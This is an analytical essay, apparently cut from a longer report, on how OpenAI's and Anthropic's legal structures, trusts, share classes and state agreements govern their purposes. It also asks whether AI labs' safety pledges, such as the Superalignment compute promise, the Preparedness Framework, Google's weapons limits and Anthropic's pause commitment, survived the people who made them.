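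Anthropic's founders already disagreed with the 2015 announcement on openness before they left OpenAI. *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (Z Finance, 2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that while OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share research, Amodei pressed for reviews of information that might be dangerous and made much of his team's code private. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026) accuses the company of refusing openness and competition. OpenAI and Google signed, but *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) notes that both still depend on selling access to closed models, so signing required little sacrifice. Anthropic can point out that the 2015 announcement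 called for sharing AI only as widely as was safe.

A looser test is whether a company would give something up for the part of the mission its founders thought most important. Musk fails it by his own standard, since he dropped xAI's public benefit status while suing OpenAI over its nonprofit purpose. Murati never claimed to be rescuing OpenAI's mission. Sutskever's company has forgone revenue, but outsiders have seen too little of its work to judge whether its safety research is ahead of its capabilities. That leaves Anthropic, whose founders left largely over safety and have since built one of the most powerful AI companies in the world.

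### Whether leaving helped

People who think the departure saved the safety purpose point out that Amodei asked for the power to stop releases and OpenAI refused in 2020, so if he had stayed, he could only have tried to persuade. OpenAI's later history supports them. Its board dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out, and the next year both leaders of the Superalignment team resigned, one of whom, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic. At Anthropic, by contrast, people worried about catastrophe ran the company and wrote its legal purpose.

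They also argue that a successful careful company can change its rivals. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company aims to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued comparable documents within about a year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost. He calls its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate, and thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

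The opposing view is that the split created another competitor. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Roose reported in the New York Times a few months later that some OpenAI executives had hurried because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Anthropic was one of the few companies that could have done so, and its existence may have sped up the race even though it held Claude back. The race might well have started anyway, since Google also had a capable chatbot that it had not released.

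Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explains how sincere people could end up racing. He joined Anthropic in 2024 and left in 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He believes the founders meant what they said. But anyone who thinks Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good has a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise toward that end easier to justify. He recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. This is the kind of goal displacement Michels described, except that people protect the organization in the name of its purpose.

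Several former allies now say much the same in public. On November 18, 2026, the day before the share listing, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) endorsed a statement that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a narrower criticism. Soares is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he thinks that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the conditions that seem to make it necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders have not.

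The critics' other charge is that the departure removed the people most likely to defend OpenAI's purpose. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, which weakens the protests of those who remain. Before leaving, the safety group won some arguments at OpenAI. According to 量子位, Clark objected to giving the rapper Kanye West early access to GPT-3, and the invitation never went out. Z Finance reports that the group's worry that GPT-3 might turn out to be AGI held up Microsoft's $1 billion for months.

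But these victories depended on Altman and his colleagues being willing to listen. A couple of dozen more safety-minded employees probably would not have changed the result in November 2023, when more than 700 signed the letter for Altman. Amodei might have mattered more, since he had run research and could have been a credible replacement. Reuters reported that the directors asked him that weekend to become chief executive and to consider merging the two companies, and that he declined both. So the board could still reach the person it most plausibly needed, but by then he had his own company to run. The evidence that leaving added a competitor is therefore stronger than the evidence that staying would have protected OpenAI.

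Anthropic now has dissenters too. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him a day later, according to The State of AI, and kept his job, so senior people there can still object without leaving. In November, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) described staff at both companies who suspected their leaders cared more about winning than about whether the newest internal models were safe to release. Some wanted to halt all training of new models.

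## Who can change the purpose of OpenAI and Anthropic now?

Employees who suspect that their leaders care too much about winning can protest or resign, but only votes by particular people can change the company's legal purpose. Most of the rules are now public, because California published its agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic had to issue a prospectus before it sold shares. The rules also show who could let a purpose lapse without amending it, by appointing directors who ignore it.

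### The conditions on OpenAI

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, might have sued to stop its 2025 restructuring, so it was not safe to go ahead without their agreement. Both agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, acts for the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI made commitments similar to Delaware's in a signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).

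The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns the company's Class N shares. While it holds them, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, although the agreement does not describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission, to sell itself or material assets, or to weaken the Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares with the right to vote for directors, except in some acquisitions.

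All of this depends on the nonprofit's own directors, who may decide to give up the Class N shares. A Danish foundation needs a public authority's consent to change its charter, but OpenAI's nonprofit only has to notify the California attorney general. It must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's stated mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only once the notice includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement gives the attorney general no veto, but state charity law allows the attorney general to go to court, and 21 days is long enough to ask a judge for an order. Unlike Musk, the attorney general would not first have to prove a right to sue.

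The events that require notice do not include a change to the mission in the nonprofit's own certificate. OpenAI agreed only that this mission would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", and made no express promise about later years. In practice, though, OpenAI could hardly change it quietly, because the company's mission has to match the nonprofit's and changing the company's mission requires notice.

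The agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it, so a future attorney general who cared less about the matter could release OpenAI. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) said "it wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for easier terms because the structure was getting in the way of a share offering at a good price.

### Safety decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors must usually balance the mission against profit, but on "safety and security issues" the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware law permits this rule because a certificate can vary how a board manages its company.

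The rule partly answers critics who had warned that directors would merely balance the mission against profit, but the board still decides what counts as a safety issue. Suppose a new model is ready, a rival is about to release its own, and two engineers want another month of testing. The board cannot consider lost sales if it treats the delay as a safety question, but it can weigh them with other factors if it treats the launch date as a business question. Even under the strict rule, the mission is so broad that a director could honestly conclude that humanity benefits most from an early release.

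The Safety and Security Committee provides a second check. It can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the agreement required a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In 2020 OpenAI refused to give Dario Amodei's safety team the power to stop a product release. The committee's directors now hold a version of that power. The nonprofit's board granted the committee its authority through a written consent in September 2024, so the board can also narrow that authority after notifying California.

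### Two boards with mostly the same members

The power to replace the directors of OpenAI's company means little if the people who hold it would be replacing themselves. According to Fortune, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board in June 2026, and a critic in the article thought they were no more constrained than in 2023. These directors owe their loyalty to the mission when they act for the nonprofit, but when they act for the company they must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, except on safety and security.

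OpenAI agreed that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would stay off the company's board. It also agreed that by October 28, 2026, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline. Two such directors would still be a minority of the nonprofit's board. To address the overlap between the two boards, the agreement also provides for annual training on the two sets of duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps teach.

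Overlapping boards help keep the nonprofit's directors informed about the company. By Helen Toner's account, the nonprofit's outside directors knew too little about it in 2023. But OpenAI can inform nonprofit directors without also seating them on the company's board. Kolter already has the right to attend all the company's board and committee meetings and to receive the same information as its directors, and OpenAI could give the other nonprofit directors the same rights.

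### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic is not a charity, so no attorney general supervises its purpose. Its founders made it a public benefit corporation but did not think that was enough. In explaining its structure, Anthropic argued that this legal form allows directors to consider the public but "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". The founders tried to make up for this by dividing the votes among different classes of stock.

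Anthropic described the arrangement on October 26, 2026, in the draft prospectus of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic noted in the draft that it "may be changed", so details may differ in the final version. On November 18 Anthropic priced the offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). By the close two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026) for about $93.5 billion.

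| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
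| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's single Class T share works like the OpenAI nonprofit's Class N shares, except that the trust elects a majority of the board rather than all of it. It reached that majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the trust then had four of the seven seats, Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, and the investors' representative held one.

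The trust soon lost its majority in practice. Jay Kreps, who held one of its seats, resigned in May, and the trust had not filled the seat by early October. For at least four months, the board had three trust directors and three others, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust kept its legal right to a majority throughout, but it was slow to fill the seat.

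*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the draft gives Anthropic's trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and loops reports that the company must notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. If they object, they must act through the directors they choose. OpenAI's committee can stop a release by itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees would first have to persuade or replace a board majority.

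### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. Like the old trustees of Dartmouth College, they elect their own successors. They are independent of investors and management and hold no stock in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees who filled four of the five seats in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

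So half of the sitting trustees had served for less than six months when the company went public. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, had also left, and in a statement released by Anthropic he praised the leadership's commitment to safety. Anthropic announced his departure along with the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who is already missing from Lichtenberg's list. The trust has often replaced its members in the few years it has existed.

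After reading the October draft, Mowshowitz wrote that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be enough for its main task, since trustees can recognize a director with good judgment without understanding neural networks. But they also have to notice when directors have become too relaxed about safety. A global health executive, a security expert, an economist and a physicist may have to rely on the company's own staff to tell them, as the board of the invented vaccine laboratory relied on its director. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share offering to put more pressure on the structure, which would make independent technical advice more valuable.

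### The founders' share

The single Class F share belongs to a limited liability company whose members are the seven founders. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on nearly everything shareholders decide, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by selling more stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their holding, and the share lets them do so without losing control. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say in how the group votes. Founders also keep the votes on some of the shares they give away. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found two irrevocable proxies under which Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

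If they vote together, the founders have at least 55 percent of the votes, more than the 50.1 percent, because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders' combined 1.7 billion shares are a tenth of that total, and a larger fraction of the Class A stock because some of the 17 billion are Class N. These shares therefore give them at least a tenth of the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes, or about five points.

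If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders left for 90 days. Until then, its voting power stays the same as founders leave, so if only three were left, two of them could cast 50.1 percent of the vote.

Anthropic defends this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The founders accepted worse odds for their company by leaving OpenAI, and investors who want faster growth cannot outvote them. Popular AI objects that the arrangement concentrates authority over AI safety, access and acceptable uses in a small group. Like a self-electing board, the Class F share protects the purpose only while the people voting it still hold to that purpose,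 and Michels's socialist officials were also founders or veterans of their party.

Once the Class F share ends, holders of Class A stock will elect the directors whom the trust does not. The board will have three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need several annual elections to replace everyone they elect. Companies once used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. If it passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

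### Who can overrule the trustees

For years the strongest criticism of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was that nobody outside could tell whether it had any power. Anthropic's lawyers described the rules for amending it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees and the stockholders could change the trust agreement together. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so that route has presumably closed. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the agreement without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers presented as a failsafe to protect stockholders from the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful, but the lawyers did not say how large it was.

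AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, concluded that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. It argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. The academic paper that Fortune discussed in June 2026 described this power to end the trust as the main weakness of a structure otherwise preferable to OpenAI's. In early October loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate that would let shareholders override the trust and inferred that the mechanism must be in the still-secret trust agreement. Two weeks later Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described a trust that could fill the board and block major decisions under undisclosed terms.

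On October 26, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement. This largely answered the complaint about secrecy, but not the one about power. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The offering therefore seems to have moved the failsafe from investors to the company's managers and staff, who are now best placed to remove the trust's check on management. In 2023 it protected investors, who could in principle band together against trustees who were ruining the company. Public investors can now never have more than 49.9 percent of the general vote, so if the rule counts all the votes together, they cannot form any majority without the founders.

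The override is defensible. Trustees choose their own successors, so a trust could drift for decades with nobody to correct it, and employees who joined for the mission may judge that drift better than investors would. The trust was also originally described as "a kind of modest experiment", and it is sensible for an experiment to have a way out. But the override makes the trust strongest on questions where the founders and employees have no strong feelings. When they do, for example about keeping a chief executive, the trustees can prevail only if the founders or the employees refuse to join the override.

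### Who can sue

Shareholders in a public benefit corporation can also defend its purpose by suing over how the directors balance it against profit. To sue, they must own at least 2 percent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

The threshold for suing is much lower at listed companies. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a lawsuit would have required stock worth about $19 billion. After the listing, $2 million is enough, or 24,097 shares at the offering price. An advocacy group with a wealthy donor could buy that many shares, sue, and still own them afterwards. While OpenAI remains unlisted, a lawsuit over its balancing takes about $17 billion in stock at its $852 billion valuation. The Foundation and Microsoft easily have that much, but the Foundation can replace the directors without suing, and Microsoft is unlikely to sue OpenAI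 for being too commercial. If OpenAI lists its shares, its threshold will also drop to $2 million, which would let some critics of the offering sue.

Winning such a lawsuit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. Suppose Anthropic's directors approve the release of a risky model because a competitor is about to release a similar one, and a shareholder sues. The statute's lenient standard only requires a decision that sensible people could defend. The directors can show the judge a safety review, minutes of a long discussion and an argument that a company that falls behind loses its influence over the industry. They can meet the standard even if the judge thinks the argument is wrong.

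Two further provisions of the Delaware statute protect directors. First, owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, so a plaintiff cannot win merely by showing that a director has a fortune in Anthropic shares. Second, unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails at balancing has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so companies can excuse such directors from paying damages. A successful plaintiff might get a court order but rarely money, which leaves lawyers little reason to take the case. The right to sue is useful mainly against a board that does not discuss the balance at all, or one whose members have a personal stake in a particular deal.

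Outsiders who want to argue about the balance need more information than the statute guarantees them. OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. Anthropic also promises a yearly public report. Its president, Daniela Amodei, opens the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) by claiming significant progress but adds, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." The trust contributes a closing commentary. No agreement with a state obliges Anthropic to keep publishing these reports, so its promise is closer to the one Redis made about its license than to OpenAI's.

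### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four events that could change either company's purpose. The Anthropic entries are based on the October draft and, for the override of the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading.

| Case | Company | Who decides, and by what vote | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders leave | OpenAI | The nonprofit's directors, who appoint the company's board by an ordinary vote | The two attorneys general, if directors neglect the mission |
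| | Anthropic | Remaining founders cast 50.1% of the vote. With fewer than three for 90 days, that power ends and Class A holders decide general matters | The trust, through the majority of directors it elects |
| Trustees or nonprofit directors change one by one | OpenAI | The remaining nonprofit directors elect each successor | The attorneys general, over directors' conduct but not the choice of person |
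| | Anthropic | The remaining trustees elect each successor for one year | The founders and employees, by overruling the trust together |
| Most staff threaten to go | OpenAI | The boards, with no staff vote | The attorneys general, if directors give up the mission to keep the staff |
| | Anthropic | The board. Founders and employees can also vote to overrule the trust | Shareholders with $2 million in stock, by lawsuit |
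| Shareholders want the purpose amended | OpenAI | The company's board and a shareholder majority, with the nonprofit's written approval | Both attorneys general, after advance notice |
| | Anthropic | The board and a shareholder majority, in which the founders have 50.1% | Shareholders with $2 million in stock, by lawsuit |

If the founders leave OpenAI, little changes on paper, because they have no special votes. Sam Altman has one seat on each board, and the nonprofit's directors could replace him at any time. Anthropic would change much more. Its trust has the legal right to a majority of the board, but shareholders can override the trust, and the founders now have the deciding vote among shareholders. Once enough founders leave, the override loses its most powerful participants, and in Mowshowitz's view the trust will run the company. The trust would then be about as powerful as OpenAI's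 nonprofit is now, but without an attorney general to supervise it.

If the founders left Anthropic because they disagreed with the board, three of them could preserve the Class F share by remaining members of their limited liability company, provided the founders' agreement lets people stay on as members after they quit their jobs. People outside the company would then hold most of its shareholder vote.

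**Trustees or directors change one by one.** This is the hardest case to guard against, since each appointment looks routine. Suppose the nonprofit has eight directors and replaces one a year. After eight years, nobody who signed the 2025 agreement would remain, and California would never have received a notice, because appointing a new director does not require one. The attorney general's staff meet members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior company managers every quarter, though, so they would at least know the new directors.

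Anthropic's purpose could drift faster than OpenAI's. Its five trustees serve one-year terms, so all of them could be replaced within a year, and they choose new trustees without needing anyone's approval. But the founders and employees could use the override if they thought the new trustees had forgotten the mission. OpenAI has no such override. A court can remove a charity's directors for breaking their duties, but not for being less alert to danger than their predecessors.

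The conditions of 2025 would not have stopped the letter of November 2023 in which most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. OpenAI's directors still cannot keep employees from leaving, and the nonprofit now has more to lose if they do, because it holds a large stake in the company. The nonprofit has gained one argument, which applies if the dispute began over a release that the Safety and Security Committee had stopped. The company's directors could not lawfully reverse the committee's decision in order to protect the share price, but they could still reverse it on the ground that a laboratory with no staff cannot make AI safe for anyone.

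Anthropic's employees can vote on certain matters, but Rijo found that they lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees could threaten to move to a rival, but anyone who left would give up the vote. It would make more sense to stay and help the founders overrule the trust. That would be calmer than what happened at OpenAI, and Microsoft would not need to offer anyone a job. It would also be easier, because the OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter had to say they were ready to leave, while Anthropic's could defeat a board that had good reasons without risking their salaries. Whether they would do so depends on what the directors told them. OpenAI's directors lost the support of nearly all the staff after explaining almost nothing.

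The stated purposes of OpenAI and Anthropic are currently quite safe from their investors. In Delaware, a company's board must propose an amendment to the certificate of incorporation before shareholders can approve it by simple majority. OpenAI's investors would therefore have to persuade directors appointed by the nonprofit, then the nonprofit itself, and then wait while two states examined the plan. Anthropic's investors would have to persuade a board with a majority appointed by its trust, and then the founders.

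Investors could also try to end the purpose by selling the whole company. OpenAI's nonprofit must approve any sale, and at Anthropic the trust's directors and the founders would both have a say. According to a Cooley note, a court has held that the usual duty to get the best price when selling control does not apply to a public benefit corporation, so the boards would have some freedom to refuse a high bid.

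The purposes are also so broad that investors have little reason to amend them. A shareholder who wants Anthropic to grow faster only needs the directors to believe that growth serves "the long-term benefit of humanity". But such a shareholder has no direct say in choosing the directors while the Class F share lasts, and afterwards would help elect only a minority of them. Amazon and Google would not gain votes even then, because their nonvoting shares generally convert to Class A stock only when sold to someone else.

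## Have AI companies' safety commitments outlasted the people who made them?

A purpose as broad as benefiting humanity gives an engineer no guidance on when to stop training a model. AI companies have therefore made narrower public promises, such as reserving computers for safety research, staying out of weapons, or pausing when their precautions fall behind. Several companies dropped or weakened such promises while the people responsible for them were still in charge, so departures alone don't explain why these promises lapse.

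### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company pledged that, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had obtained so far would go to the team's work. Computing power here means the chips that train and run its models. The pledge was not legally binding, and OpenAI's executives reviewed how the chips were divided every quarter.

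*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that share. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between quarterly reviews, but the company's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

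The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. On one reading, OpenAI could have kept the promise by giving the team 5 percent of its July 2023 computing power each year. If OpenAI had 100 units that year and its capacity doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth, when OpenAI would have had 800 units.

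Most of the sources thought the chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped coming to work. He had been the team's only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. By either account, OpenAI was breaking the promise before the team's two leaders resigned in May 2024. Their resignations ended the team, which had about 25 other members. OpenAI folded its work into broader research, according to Goldman (2024), and Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman.

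Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike's criticisms by calling for more rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building, rather than theories about controlling future ones. That summer Altman also described the 20 percent as a commitment to safety work across the whole company. That promise is much easier to keep, since the company decides which work counts as safety.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

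OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after Altman's return. Under the framework, staff would score each new model's risks in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" in any area with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that scored "critical". The company's leadership made these decisions, and its board could reverse them. Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist on leave from MIT, led the team responsible for the framework until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to other research.

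OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework kept the basic rule that models with high capability in a tracked area need adequate safeguards before release, and models with critical capability also need them during development. But OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked areas, saying it would handle that risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. It also gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

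The central rule survived the departure of the person who had run the program, and OpenAI added the exceptions under the same chief executive who had adopted the original. The exception for competitors is defensible because OpenAI adds less danger by offering a dangerous capability that anyone can already get from a rival, but the exception also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

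### Google and DeepMind

Google's AI principles grew out of employee protests against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage. In the spring of 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter against the contract, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew it. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

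Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead it and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles refer to human oversight and to international law and human rights but rule out no category of work. Google could make the change alone because it had made the promise only to the public. Sundar Pichai, who had announced the list in 2018, was still chief executive.

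When Demis Hassabis and his cofounders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, Google reportedly promised that the military would not use DeepMind's technology and that an ethics board would oversee it. Google never published the board's membership, and by most accounts the board met once. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a separate legal status, including a structure used by nonprofits, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

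Google gave no detailed public reason for the refusal, but it was in a much stronger position than DeepMind, which lost about £477 million in 2019 and depended on Google for money and computers. DeepMind's founders could have left, but they would have needed another backer of similar size. Hassabis stayed and became head of all of Google's main AI research in 2023.

A reorganization can end oversight without anyone intending to break a promise. In 2016 DeepMind's health division appointed a panel of outside reviewers who could examine its work for British hospitals and publish their findings. The panel ended after Google took over the division's main product in 2018. DeepMind said a panel designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one.

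### Anthropic's promise to pause

Of these promises, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 came closest to a rule that could stop the company. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter tests.

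Under this scheme, Anthropic would pause work on more capable models, or delay their release, if it could build stronger models faster than it could put the required precautions in place. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said that only the board could amend it, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

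The policy led Anthropic to build filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard it put into force in May 2025. But the company also revised the policy, and it keeps a public log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In the same month that ASL-3 took effect, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The 2023 version had also promised a definition of ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, but in February 2026 the company acknowledged that the higher levels were still largely undefined.

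Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, but recommends a much higher standard for the industry, one that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

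| | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| If safety measures fall behind | Anthropic must pause training or delay release | Anthropic may pause if it thinks this appropriate |
| Danger from competitors' models | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Part of the reason for not promising to act alone |
| Goals for future safety work | Required measures for each level | Public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
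| Outside scrutiny | Publication of the policy and a formal process for changes | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances |

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The US government had turned toward competitiveness and away from regulation. Some safeguards might be impossible for a single company, since a RAND report had found that protecting model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states was not currently possible.

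These reasons are serious, but Anthropic knew about the competition in 2023, when it made the promise. The promise to pause was meant to bind the company even when stopping would look unwise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this change the policy's most significant update yet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among those the company abandoned. Anthropic replies that no pause had yet come due, and that it changed the rule openly before reaching the higher levels. A company that waited until the rule applied would have looked worse, but the public would have learned whether it would keep its promise.

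### Whether turnover explains the changes

| Promise | Who could change it | Were the people responsible still there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power (2023) | OpenAI's executives | Yes, until the team's leaders left in May 2024 | OpenAI fell short before they left, then dissolved the team |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) | OpenAI's leadership, subject to its board | Altman was, but Mądry had moved to other work | OpenAI kept the basic rule and added exceptions in 2025 |
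| DeepMind's outside oversight (2014) | Google | Yes | The ethics board reportedly met once, and Google refused independence in 2021 |
| Google's limits on weapons and surveillance (2018) | Google | Yes, Pichai | Google dropped them in 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause (2023) | Anthropic's board, after consulting its trust | Yes, all seven founders | Anthropic replaced it in 2026 |

In each of these cases, the people behind the promise had not left before it failed, which suggests that departures are not the usual cause. Altman was also still in charge when OpenAI omitted the promise to assist a safer rival from its 2026 principles. The Preparedness Framework is a modest example of a rule that survived a change of leadership in the team that ran it.

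Departures still mattered below the top. The Superalignment team lost its best advocate when Sutskever lost his influence. At Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky argued for the 2026 changes. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky had not worked there when the company made its commitments. He now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. But he could only recommend the changes, and the founders had the power to refuse them but agreed.

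Whether a commitment lasted seems to have depended more on how hard it was to keep than on who was in charge. OpenAI's chips were scarce when the safety team asked for them. Google's pledge kept it out of military work while governments were buying more AI. Anthropic carried out the ASL-3 measures, which it could do "at reasonable costs", but withdrew from the higher ones, which it expected to be very expensive or impossible. On this account, a change of leaders matters mainly because new leaders may be less willing to make such sacrifices.

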